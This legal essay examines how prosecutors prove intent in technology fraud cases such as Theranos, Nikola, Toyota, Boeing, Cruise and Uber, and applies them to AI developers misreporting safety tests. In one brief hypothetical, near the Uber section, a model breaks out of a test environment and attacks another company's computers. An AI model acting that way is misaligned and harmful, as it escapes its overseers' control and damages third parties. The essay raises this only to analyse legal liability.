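Defendants rarely admit knowing that a statement was false, so prosecutors usually have to prove that knowledge from the surrounding facts. In archived guidance, the Justice Department advises prosecutors that a jury can infer intent from everything the defendant said and did, and suggests looking for letters of complaint. If customers complained that an advertisement misled them and the company kept using it, the jury may conclude that the company intended to mislead. An outside researcher might give an AI developer the same kind of warning by showing that its published refusal rate is wrong.

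The speaker must have known the truth when she spoke, so the natural starting point is the test logs, which show what the results were and when they arrived. Because logs do not show who read them, prosecutors would also look for records of who opened the file, calendar entries for the meeting where the team discussed it, and messages sent afterwards. A chief executive who replied "this can't go in the deck" has shown that she read the results, understood them and knew how investors would view them.

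Drafts can be even more useful because they show how a claim changed. Suppose the first version of a system card reads "refuses 99 per cent of requests in English" and the published version leaves out "in English". The editing history may show who deleted the words, and a comment in the margin may explain why. Sometimes the reason is innocent, such as a word limit or an editor who did not realise the language mattered. The deletion looks much worse if a tester restored the words and someone deleted them again. A developer may be able to withhold its lawyers' advice on the drafts, but courts do not protect advice that a client used to commit fraud.

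Insiders can explain what the documents meant to the people who wrote them. In the Bank of New England case, a former teller's testimony connected the head teller to the decision not to report McDonough. Prosecutors also had a memo on how staff should treat multiple transactions, a branch manual with similar instructions and evidence that an auditor had discussed the subject with the head tellers. Witnesses who hope for lighter sentences have a reason to blame their bosses, and defence lawyers will remind the jury of this, so prosecutors want documents that support the testimony.

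A company's later conduct can also be evidence of what it knew and intended. The First Circuit allowed the jury to consider how little the bank did after learning that the authorities were investigating McDonough, since this might show its attitude at the time of the withdrawals. After its own investigation of the withdrawals, the bank concluded in an internal memo that whoever managed the branch "would have to have known that something strange was going on", and prosecutors used the memo at trial.

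## Prosecutions for false claims about what a technology could do

Federal prosecutors have won several fraud cases against founders who lied about their technology. Most of the victims were investors, whose money easily meets the property requirement. Prosecutors less often bring charges for defrauding the technology's users, and the Theranos trials show how much harder that can be to prove.

### Theranos

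Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003 and promised fast, cheap and accurate tests using a drop of blood from a fingertip. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her boyfriend at the time, joined in 2009 and became president and chief operating officer. Theranos began testing customers in Walgreens pharmacies in the autumn of 2013 and sold shares privately over the next year.

Theranos's own device, the Edison, was unreliable and performed very few of the tests. Investors were told otherwise, according to the appeals court opinion that Balwani's lawyers reprinted in an *Appendix* (2026) filed with the U.S. Supreme Court.

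| What investors heard | What the trial evidence showed |
| --- | --- |
| Theranos ran its tests only on its own devices | The Edison ran 12 kinds of test, and other companies' machines did the rest |
| Pfizer and other drug companies had validated the technology | They had not, and Holmes had put their logos on the reports |
| The Defense Department had brought in $200 million of revenue | Theranos had no revenue at all in 2012 or 2013 |
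| The military was using the devices in the field | The military never used them there |
| The partnership with Walgreens was expanding | Walgreens had cut the number of stores that would offer the tests |

Prosecutors could prove without scientific evidence that some of these claims were false and that Holmes knew it. She admitted adding the logos herself. In November 2013 Balwani told her that the company had $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. Staff also staged demonstrations for important visitors, including investors. They took a visitor's blood and left him beside a Theranos device running an empty program while they secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines.

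Employees testified that they had told both executives about the Edison's failures as they happened. Erika Cheung, a junior laboratory worker, ran quality checks on samples whose correct result she knew, and said that about one check in four failed. A laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that he had warned Holmes about the laboratory while she was raising money. Federal inspectors arrived in late 2015, after the investors named in the charges had invested, and found practices that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The appeals court held that the jury could consider the inspectors' report as evidence of what Holmes knew or intended.

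A grand jury charged Holmes and Balwani with conspiring to defraud investors, conspiring to defraud patients, and ten counts of wire fraud, six involving investors and four involving patients. The judge ordered separate trials because Holmes said that Balwani had abused her.

On 3 January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three investors who bought shares in 2014. It could not agree on the counts involving three others who had bought in late 2013. Prosecutors had dropped one patient count during the trial, and the jury acquitted her of the rest. Six months later a separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts.

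### Why the juries disagreed about patients

Two of Holmes's jurors later explained why they acquitted her on the patient counts. Wayne Kaatz said in an interview published by ABC7 Chicago that the jury decided those counts early because Holmes was "one step removed" from the patients, whereas she had "final approval" over what investors were told. In Business Insider's *A juror from Elizabeth Holmes' trial explains* (2022), Susanna Stefanek said the jurors thought the laboratory was badly run, but did not think the evidence proved that Holmes had planned to get patients to pay for flawed tests. Stefanek added that it "would be one thing" if prosecutors had only needed to prove that Holmes knew the laboratory's problems might harm patients.

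Her remark describes the law fairly well. The patient charges were about money, and a wrong result mattered mainly as evidence that Theranos was selling tests it knew were unreliable. One patient had received a false positive result for HIV, and another an incorrect result about her pregnancy. According to the Idaho State Bar's *Elizabeth Holmes Theranos Founder CEO and Convicted Felon* (2022), the judge did not let patients testify about emotional impact or harm. Another count covered roughly $1.1 million that Theranos had sent to media companies for advertising, on the theory that the advertisements induced people to buy tests. An investor who had spoken to Holmes and then wired her company millions of dollars was a much simpler victim to present.

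Balwani was more directly involved in patient testing than Holmes. He oversaw the laboratory, and the evidence linked him to the delivery of inaccurate results and to the purchase of advertising in Arizona. His jury also heard from a laboratory director, a regulator and a patient who had not testified against Holmes (Rosenblatt, 2022, *Theranos ex-COO Sunny Balwani found guilty of fraud*). The trade publication Dark Daily reported that jurors saw a text in which he told Holmes, "I am responsible for everything at Theranos." His lawyers argued that prosecutors had picked out a tiny fraction of bad results and ignored millions of others.

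The juries heard different evidence, so nobody can say exactly why they disagreed. A defence lawyer pointed out to Rosenblatt that Balwani's prosecutors did not have to overcome the sympathy Holmes might have gained by describing abuse, though Stefanek said Holmes's jury had regarded that testimony as irrelevant and a bid for sympathy. Still, the verdict against Balwani shows that prosecutors can prove fraud on the users of a dangerous product if they find someone who knew it was failing and helped to sell it. At an AI developer, that person might be a head of product who reads the failure reports and approves the sales page, while the chief executive might be as far removed from the users as Holmes's jury thought she was from the patients.

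Prosecutors can also rely on payments made by someone other than the patient. Laura Perryman ran Stimwave, which made an implanted device for treating pain. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of technology fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that one of the implanted parts was a piece of plastic that did nothing. In 2024 a jury in Manhattan convicted Perryman of health care fraud and conspiracy, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison. Medicare and private insurers had paid for the useless part, so prosecutors did not need to show that any patient had lost money.

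John Tolbert, one of the 2013 investors, testified at Balwani's trial that Holmes had said on a conference call that Theranos devices were on military medical helicopters. In a recording of the call, she instead said that Theranos was "doing a lot of work for special operations command". Prosecutors played the recording at Holmes's trial, where the jury deadlocked on the count involving Tolbert, but not at Balwani's, where the jury convicted. The recording may not explain the different outcomes, since Holmes's jury also deadlocked on the counts involving the other two 2013 investors. The appeals court treated Tolbert's account as an honest mistake of memory.

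### Sentences and appeals

Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. They had faced the same recommended range because the judge used the same number of investor victims and the same $120 million loss for both. He also ordered them to repay $452 million between them, including $54.5 million to Safeway and Walgreens, Theranos's former business partners.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in *USA v. Holmes* (2025) on 24 February 2025. In December it issued a slightly amended opinion and refused to rehear the case. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

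On 26 March 2026 Judge Davila cut Holmes's sentence to 123 months under a new sentencing rule that favours first-time offenders who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". Prosecutors argued that losses of more than $450 million must qualify. Davila decided that hardship depends on the victim's circumstances, and prosecutors had not identified an investor who suffered it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026). The investors had confirmed in writing that they could afford to lose their entire investment. Davila's reading of the rule is sound, but it means that Holmes benefited from having chosen rich victims. The patients did not affect the result because the jury had acquitted her of defrauding them.

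Holmes has also asked President Trump to shorten her sentence, and her request was still pending in January 2026, according to The Guardian's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to commute prison sentence* (2026). She may move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid's *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026).

### Nikola's rolling truck

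Trevor Milton, who founded the truck maker Nikola, spoke directly to the public, whereas Theranos sold its shares privately to people who could ask questions. In 2018 Nikola posted a video of its first hydrogen-electric truck travelling along a desert road. The truck could not move under its own power, so staff had towed it to the top of a slope and let it roll down.

Hindenburg Research, a firm that bets on share prices falling, exposed the video in September 2020. Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power. This was arguably correct, since the company had only described the truck as "in motion", but that description was a half-truth because viewers naturally assumed the truck worked.

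Nikola's shares had begun trading in June 2020, and Milton promoted the company on Twitter, podcasts and television. Prosecutors in Manhattan accused him of targeting individual investors. Among other things, he had said that Nikola was producing cheap hydrogen when it had produced none. Prosecutors relied on what he knew about the company's real progress, and said senior colleagues had raised concerns about his public statements. His lawyers argued that he had been describing the company's plans in good faith.

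In October 2022 the jury convicted Milton of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him of another securities fraud count. One of the wire fraud counts concerned Peter Hicks, who had accepted options to buy Nikola shares as partial payment for a ranch in Utah. The judge sentenced Milton to four years in prison and fined him $1 million, according to Clean Trucking's *Trump pardons Nikola founder, convicted felon Trevor Milton* (2025).

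President Trump pardoned Milton on 27 March 2025, while Milton was appealing. Two weeks earlier, prosecutors had asked the judge to order him to pay $680 million to shareholders and $15.2 million to Hicks, and the pardon ended that request, according to Axios' *Trump pardons Nikola founder Trevor Milton* (2025). Milton and his wife had given $1.8 million to a group supporting Trump's campaign less than a month before the 2024 election. Trump said people told him that what Milton "did wrong" was to support him early.

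After Nikola went bankrupt, Milton claimed nearly $70 million from what remained of the company. In September 2025 a judge refused to let him rely on the pardon to save those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Nikola CEO's Trump Pardon Defense Nixed by Bankruptcy Court* (2025). Nikola had settled with the SEC in 2021 for $125 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

Milton's case is the better guide to how a listed AI developer's public statements could lead to charges. Prosecutors did not have to show that he had met the retail investors or sent them documents, and a social media post could support a charge just as an investor presentation could.

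### False claims about AI

AI washing means falsely claiming that a product uses AI, or overstating what its AI does. The first SEC cases under that name were civil and fairly small. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled accusations that they had advertised AI abilities they did not have. Delphia had claimed to use AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

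The clearest criminal case about an AI product's performance involves Kubient, an advertising technology company. Its software, KAI, was supposed to detect when programs rather than people were viewing online advertisements. In its 2020 share offering, the company told investors that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300 per cent more fraud than competing products. The SEC said Kubient had analysed no real data. Paul Roberts, the chief executive, had used made-up results to justify about $1.3 million of revenue that Kubient had not earned, and lied to its auditors. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and in March 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

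His plea meant that no jury had to decide whether he knew the results were false. That question would not have been difficult, because a person who orders fake test results knows they are fake. The case resembles a false evaluation of an AI model more closely than Theranos does, but prosecutors presented it as an accounting fraud.

Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, has not been found guilty. He raised more than $40 million by saying that the app's AI completed purchases "without human intervention", and he claimed a success rate of between 93 and 97 per cent. Prosecutors allege that the real automation rate was "effectively zero", because contractors in a Philippine call centre, and later in Romania, were placing the orders by hand.

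Much of the indictment is about concealment. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and had staff prioritize investors' orders to make the app seem to work smoothly. When a news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, he allegedly said that humans completed purchases only in certain "edge cases". If prosecutors prove these facts, he will have difficulty arguing that he misunderstood his own technology.

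Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describes his case as the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement. The court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November 2026, but as of early December there were no public reports of a plea deal, a trial date or a verdict. The SEC is also suing him, and that case has moved slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain.

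Presto Automation made a similar claim, but its case ended in a civil settlement. The company sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and told the public that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers. In January 2025, the SEC found that most orders had needed human help and that Presto had not disclosed that another company at first supplied the speech technology. Presto agreed not to break the law in the future, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's cooperation and poor finances.

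Both companies credited AI with work that people were quietly doing. Presto's system did take some orders by itself, whereas Nate's AI allegedly did almost nothing. The cases also require proof of different states of mind. The SEC relied on a provision that covers negligent misstatements, so it did not have to show that anyone at Presto had lied. To convict Saniger, prosecutors must prove that he lied. The allegations about the dashboard and the investors' orders bear on that question, and without them his case might look more like Presto's.

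In other AI prosecutions, the technology is mostly part of the sales pitch. Joonko sold software that was supposed to use AI to help employers find diverse candidates. In June 2024 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused its founder, Ilit Raz, of inventing customers and revenue to raise at least $21 million. The SEC called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". Prosecutors would not need to examine the software to prove the allegations, which included forged bank statements and contracts.

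The indictment in the iLearningEngines case is similar but alleges far larger sums. Prosecutors say many of the company's customers were shell companies controlled by employees, friends and relatives. According to Debevoise, the company allegedly sent them investors' and lenders' money, which they sent back as if paying for software. In August 2024 a research firm accused the company of faking its revenue, and its shares fell by more than half. Prosecutors say the executives responded by giving a lender a false confirmation of a contract. The company filed for bankruptcy that December. The charges against its former chief executive and finance chief remain allegations.

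### How a disputed safety evaluation differs

Holmes, Balwani, Milton and Roberts all misled investors about facts that existed at the time. They could tell without an expert that the reports carried borrowed logos, that the truck had no way of moving itself, or that KAI had not analysed the data. The defendants or their staff also staged demonstrations, such as the blood tests and the rolling truck, and a jury could reasonably conclude that nobody would go to that trouble for a claim they thought was true. Honest hopes for the product did not help much. Kaatz said that he and the other jurors respected Holmes's belief in her technology, but they still convicted her on four counts.

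Suppose instead that an AI developer reports that its new model gives little help with biological weapons. The tests took place, and the published scores are accurate. Half of the developer's specialists agree with the conclusion, while the others think the tests were too easy and the model is dangerous. An executive who sides with the first group may be wrong, or swayed by the launch date, but as in *Omnicare*, an honest opinion is not a lie just because it is mistaken.

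The Theranos trials included an argument of this kind. Kingshuk Das, who became laboratory director in 2016, reviewed old test data and concluded that the Edison had never worked properly. When he told Holmes, she blamed the laboratory's procedures, not the device. The appeals court agreed with her lawyers that prosecutors had presented some of Das's expert opinion as ordinary witness testimony. It upheld her conviction because he was qualified to testify as an expert, other employees had described the same problems, and most of the other lies did not depend on whether the device was accurate.

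If a prosecution rested only on the disputed evaluation, the prosecutor would have no other lies to rely on. Expert witnesses would also find it harder to agree. Cheung could test an Edison on a sample with a known result, and a patient could take a second HIV test, but there may be no known answer for checking whether a model could help with a weapon that nobody has built.

As with an estimated probability, prosecutors would find it easier to challenge the developer's account of its method than its claim that the model was safe. If the developer told investors that an independent laboratory had approved the results when its own staff had written the approval, a jury could understand the lie without deciding whether the model was safe.

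## Prosecutions for false claims about safety

The founders who lied about what their technology could do mostly deceived investors. In the leading cases about safety, prosecutors accused large companies, or people who worked for them, of deceiving customers or a federal agency. Nearly all the companies settled, so courts have seldom tested the government's reading of the law.

| Case | Target of the deception | Offence charged | Result for the company | Result for individuals |
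| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toyota, 2014 | Car buyers | Wire fraud | $1.2 billion penalty; charge deferred, then dropped | No charges |
| Boeing, 2021 | Aviation regulator | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Two settlements; charge dismissed in 2025 | One pilot tried for fraud and acquitted |
| Uber, 2022 | FTC | Obstruction and hiding a felony (security chief only) | No charges, in return for admissions | Conviction; probation |
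| Cruise, 2024 | Road safety regulator | Falsifying a record | $500,000 fine; charge deferred | No charges |

### Toyota

On 28 August 2009 a Lexus travelling at more than 100 miles per hour crashed in San Diego, killing a family of four. A dealer had put in a rubber floor mat meant for a larger model, and the mat trapped the accelerator at full throttle. Someone in the car had phoned emergency services, and newspapers soon asked what Toyota, which makes Lexus, knew about cars that sped up by themselves.

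Toyota knew a good deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the company later admitted was accurate. In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, looked into floor mats that trapped pedals. Toyota's own investigation found that the design of several models made this more likely. The company withheld those results and persuaded the agency to accept a recall of 55,000 mats and no cars. According to an internal email, this saved more than $100 million.

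After the San Diego crash, Toyota agreed to recall eight models that NHTSA had picked out, mainly from customer complaints. That autumn, Toyota engineers testing other models found that the Corolla, a bestseller that was not among the eight, had no clearance between the fully pressed pedal and the floor. One engineer ranked it among the three worst models, but nobody told NHTSA about these findings.

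Toyota was hiding a second defect, unrelated to floor mats. Some of its pedals contained a plastic that could make them stick when partly pressed. Drivers in Europe had complained about this since 2008, and Toyota had changed the pedals in new European cars. By September 2009 it had reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car, and a worried employee had listed 39 warranty claims that he thought were related.

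In early October Toyota ordered an urgent change to the American pedals. On 21 October, during its talks with NHTSA about the mats, it cancelled the order. Managers told staff to pass on the cancellation orally and put nothing in writing. Toyota has admitted that it did this to keep the agency from finding out. When it ordered the change again in December, its engineers labelled it "minor" so that the part number would stay the same and NHTSA would not notice. The label also let factories use up the old pedals first. Managers in Japan refused to let the American sales company send dealers a bulletin about the problem. NHTSA's rules would have required Toyota to disclose the bulletin to the agency.

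Meanwhile, in a November press release, the sales company called safety its "utmost concern". On 10 December it wrote on its website that it was "highly confident that we have addressed the root cause" of unwanted acceleration, which it said was trapped pedals. Two weeks later it wrote that Toyota had "absolutely not minimized public awareness of any defect". The first statement is puffery, but a jury could check the other two against the facts. The words "highly confident" make the claim about the root cause sound like an opinion, but it would probably still mislead under *Omnicare*, because readers would assume that Toyota had no strong evidence against it. On 17 November an employee in Japan had warned a senior colleague that it was "increasingly difficult" to keep saying that floor mats were the only confirmed problem.

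In January 2010, while a news outlet was preparing a story about a sticking pedal, Toyota told NHTSA about this second defect and recalled the cars. It then falsely told the agency, the public and Congress that it had first learned of sticking pedals in American cars in October 2009, when its first American reports dated from August. The later date made it look as if Toyota had acted within about 90 days. After one presentation to NHTSA, a Toyota employee read the original European complaints and reportedly exclaimed, "Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told."

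On 19 March 2014 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Toyota, but no individuals, with a single count of wire fraud. Toyota had also misled NHTSA and Congress, but prosecutors described the charge as one of defrauding consumers in the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*. Toyota signed a deferred prosecution agreement and paid $1.2 billion. Its earlier fines for reporting safety problems late totaled about $66 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. announces $1.2-billion Toyota settlement*. Toyota also had to promise never to contradict its admissions, even when defending itself against customers' lawsuits. A judge dismissed the charge in 2017.

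The most unusual part of the agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014), was an independent monitor who had to assess whether Toyota's procedures ensured that its public statements about vehicle safety in the United States were "true and accurate". The monitor could read internal documents, interview staff and take anonymous calls from employees, and reported to prosecutors at least every four months. The monitor's remit did not cover Toyota's decisions about which cars to recall. The reports were not for publication, so the customers Toyota had misled could not use them to judge its later claims. An AI developer could be made to accept a similar monitor, who would compare its draft system cards with the test logs.

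The agreement did not protect Toyota's managers from prosecution. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Toyota Gets Prosecution Deferred, No Corporate Crime Plea, No Individuals Charges* presented the lack of individual charges as a success for the company's lawyers. Judge William Pauley, who approved the deal, said he hoped prosecutors would hold the people responsible to account, but they never did. Toyota's admissions suggest one reason. The managers who hid the pedal problem were mostly in Japan, while the reassurances came from the American sales company, whose spokesperson may well have believed them. To convict a manager of wire fraud, prosecutors would have had to prove that he took part in a scheme to get customers' money, when he may only have been trying to avoid a recall.

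The Toyota case is the closest precedent for a prosecution over public safety statements, but a weak one. The parties wrote that their agreement was "not intended as precedent for other cases", and no jury or appeals court examined the charge. Toyota also admitted that it had been defending its brand image, and a court today would ask whose money it was trying to get. Existing owners paid nothing more because of the reassurances, but new buyers did pay, and Toyota was still fitting the faulty pedals to new cars while saying that it had solved the problem. Since *Kousisis*, prosecutors would not have to show that any buyer's pedal ever stuck.

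An AI developer may be more exposed to fraud charges than a carmaker because many of its customers pay every month. For example, a developer whose chatbot helped someone make a poison might announce that it had fixed "the root cause", even though its tests had found the same weakness in two other models it was selling. Prosecutors could then say that the developer had lied to obtain money from every subscriber who renewed after reading the announcement.

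In 2015 the same prosecutors' office reached a similar deal with General Motors, which had hidden a faulty ignition switch from NHTSA and car buyers. The switch was linked to 124 deaths. GM paid $900 million and accepted a monitor.

### Boeing and its pilot

The charge against Boeing concerned what its staff had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. An FAA group decided how much training pilots needed to move from the older 737 to the MAX. Boeing wanted the group to require only a short computer course, because airlines would have to pay for simulator time. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

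Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX, dealt with the FAA group. He believed that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and the group agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In November 2016 he noticed in a simulator that MCAS was operating at much lower speeds, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that Forkner and the colleague then kept the change from the FAA. The group's final report on training did not mention MCAS.

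Two MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not stop it from pushing the nose down.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement on the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility for what two of its employees had done. Only $243.6 million of the $2.5 billion settlement was a criminal penalty, while $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the families of the dead. Prosecutors did not require a monitor, partly because they had concluded that senior managers did not help with the deception.

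Prosecutors had not consulted the families, who learned of the deal after it was done. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts that in February 2020 the department told a representative of the Ethiopian victims that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later apologised and blamed an internal miscommunication. Prosecutors had also assumed that people killed in a crash were not legally victims of a lie told to a regulator. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that they were, because the FAA would have required better training if Boeing's staff had told it the truth. If an AI developer lied to a federal agency and a disaster followed, the injured might therefore have a right to be consulted before prosecutors settled, though that right gave the Boeing families little power.

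Prosecutors charged Forkner separately in October 2021 with six counts of fraud. Judge O'Connor dismissed the two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts because he did not consider MCAS a "part". The other four counts alleged that Forkner had committed wire fraud by misleading the FAA and Boeing's customers to get money from the airlines for Boeing. His lawyers told the jury in Fort Worth that Boeing's engineers had never informed him of the change to MCAS, that his message was about a misbehaving simulator, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

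The verdict does not formally contradict Boeing's admissions. The charge against Boeing did not require proof that anyone sought money, and an employer's admissions do not prove a case against its employee. But Boeing had paid heavily for a conspiracy between two men, and a jury acquitted one of fraud while prosecutors never charged the other.

Forkner's message also shows how hard it is to prosecute someone who made a false statement in good faith and later learned the truth. If he lied "unknowingly", his earlier statements were honest, so the prosecution had to rely on what he wrote and left out later. An engineer who sincerely tells a regulator that an AI model's safeguards work, and then sees them fail in a test, would be in a similar position. His first statement would not be a crime, but he would be taking a serious risk if he repeated it in a later document to the regulator.

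Boeing's own case went on for four more years. The 2021 agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024, and two days earlier a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. In May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme for preventing fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million and accept a monitor. O'Connor rejected the plea that December, objecting that the deal required the department to consider diversity in choosing the monitor and gave the court too small a role in the choice.

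O'Connor set a trial for June 2025, but it never took place. In May the department, now under a new administration, signed an agreement not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could hire its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. In November O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for passengers' safety, but said he had no authority to reject it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

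The Fifth Circuit refused to revive the case on 31 March 2026. It held that prosecutors had done enough to consult the families about the second deal, and that victims' rights do not let an appeals court review whether a dismissal was wise. It did not decide whether the 2021 deal had been lawful, because Boeing's breach had already ended it. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The Justice Department can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

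### Cruise's crash report

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the robotaxi firm Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Investors in Cruise's parent company later sued over Cruise's claims of autonomy.

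Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by videoconference the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which federal rules required to cover what happened after the collision, and again left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission in that report or in a further report ten days after the crash.

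In November 2024 federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. The fine was the general maximum for a company convicted of a federal felony, but Cruise had already paid NHTSA three times as much in a civil settlement.

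The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* lists the prosecutors' reasons for settling. Cruise had offered to cooperate after it learned that the government was investigating. It had also investigated thoroughly itself and published the findings, pointed prosecutors to facts they might want, made witnesses available and handed over some documents it could have withheld as confidential legal advice. The employees it held responsible no longer worked at the company.

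The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which carried out that internal investigation, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with NHTSA, and that the staff who briefed regulators had meant to let the video show what happened instead of describing it. The firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for an offence that requires an intention to mislead. A company may reasonably do this to avoid a trial, so the settlement is poor evidence of what a jury would have decided.

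The case is still a warning for AI developers, who often have far more data than a regulator can read. Cruise gave NHTSA the evidence but was charged because its written summary left out the worst part. Similarly, sending an agency 10,000 pages of test logs might not excuse a two-page summary that omits the one test that went badly wrong. Much would depend on what the agency had asked for. Cruise's omission made its report false because the form required an account of events after the crash. A developer answering a vaguer question would have a better defence.

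### Uber's security chief

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. The FTC was investigating Uber's data security because a hacker had broken in in 2014, and Sullivan helped to answer the agency's questions. He testified to the agency under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later he learned that two more hackers had broken in by much the same method. They had copied data on 57 million passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driving licence numbers.

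Sullivan arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through a programme that rewarded researchers for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had not taken any data. Sullivan did not tell the lawyers dealing with the FTC about this second breach, and the agency did not know of it when it settled with Uber in 2017. When a new chief executive asked what had happened, Sullivan edited a summary to remove how much personal data the hackers had taken. Uber's new management investigated further and made the breach public in November 2017.

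In October 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Sullivan of obstructing an FTC proceeding and of misprision, the crime of hiding a known felony and failing to report it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that future defendants in such cases should expect prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting that its staff had hidden the breach from the FTC and by cooperating. Prosecutors accepted this partly because Uber's new managers had come forward.

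The verdict worried many people in computer security. They pointed out that Sullivan had identified the hackers and got them to promise to delete the data. Uber's chief executive at the time knew about the payment, but prosecutors did not charge him. One of Uber's lawyers had drafted the confidentiality agreements and testified for the prosecution in return for immunity. These are fair points about who should have shared the blame, but they do not explain why the agreements contained a false statement.

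An executive who hides an AI incident could face the same two charges. Obstruction requires a pending proceeding before a federal agency, and the FTC's current inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic probably qualify. If an executive at either company learned of an incident covered by a subpoena and had it left out of the company's answers, she could be guilty even if she told no lies herself.

Misprision requires that someone else has committed a felony. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and the company paid them and called the money a research reward, the executives who arranged the payment would be in much the same position as Sullivan. If the model broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's computers, there might be no felony to hide unless a person had intended the attack.

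On appeal, the court rejected Sullivan's argument that there was no felony because the confidentiality agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact. A similar argument would probably also fail for a developer that signed a contract after a break-in calling it an approved security exercise.

A company can generally stay silent about an incident without committing either crime if no agency has opened a proceeding, no law requires a report, and nobody actively conceals what happened.

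### The inquiry into Tesla

Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, can steer, brake and change lanes, but Tesla warns drivers to stay ready to take over. In October 2022 Reuters reported a criminal investigation of Tesla that had begun the previous year. According to Fortune (2022), prosecutors were examining whether Tesla had misled consumers, investors and regulators with unsupported claims about these systems, and could charge executives as well as the company. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla had confirmed receiving Justice Department subpoenas.

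The most specific public account of the Tesla investigation is still Reuters' *In Tesla Autopilot Probe, US Prosecutors Focus on Securities, Wire Fraud*, from May 2024. It reported that prosecutors were considering securities and wire fraud over statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, that suggested the cars could drive themselves. Reuters also reported that courts allow companies a good deal of puffery, so prosecutors would probably need internal messages showing that someone knew a claim was false.

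Some of Tesla's claims were more specific than puffery. A 2016 promotional video opened with text saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. The head of Autopilot software later testified in a civil case that the car had followed a route mapped in advance. The video resembles Nikola's video of a rolling truck, although the Tesla was steering itself. Most wire fraud charges must be brought within five years, so prosecutors could no longer charge the video itself, but they could use it as evidence of a scheme that continued with later statements.

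Musk has also repeatedly predicted that fully driverless cars were about a year away. These forecasts were wrong, but he kept making them in public, which may suggest that he believed them, and that belief would be a defence.

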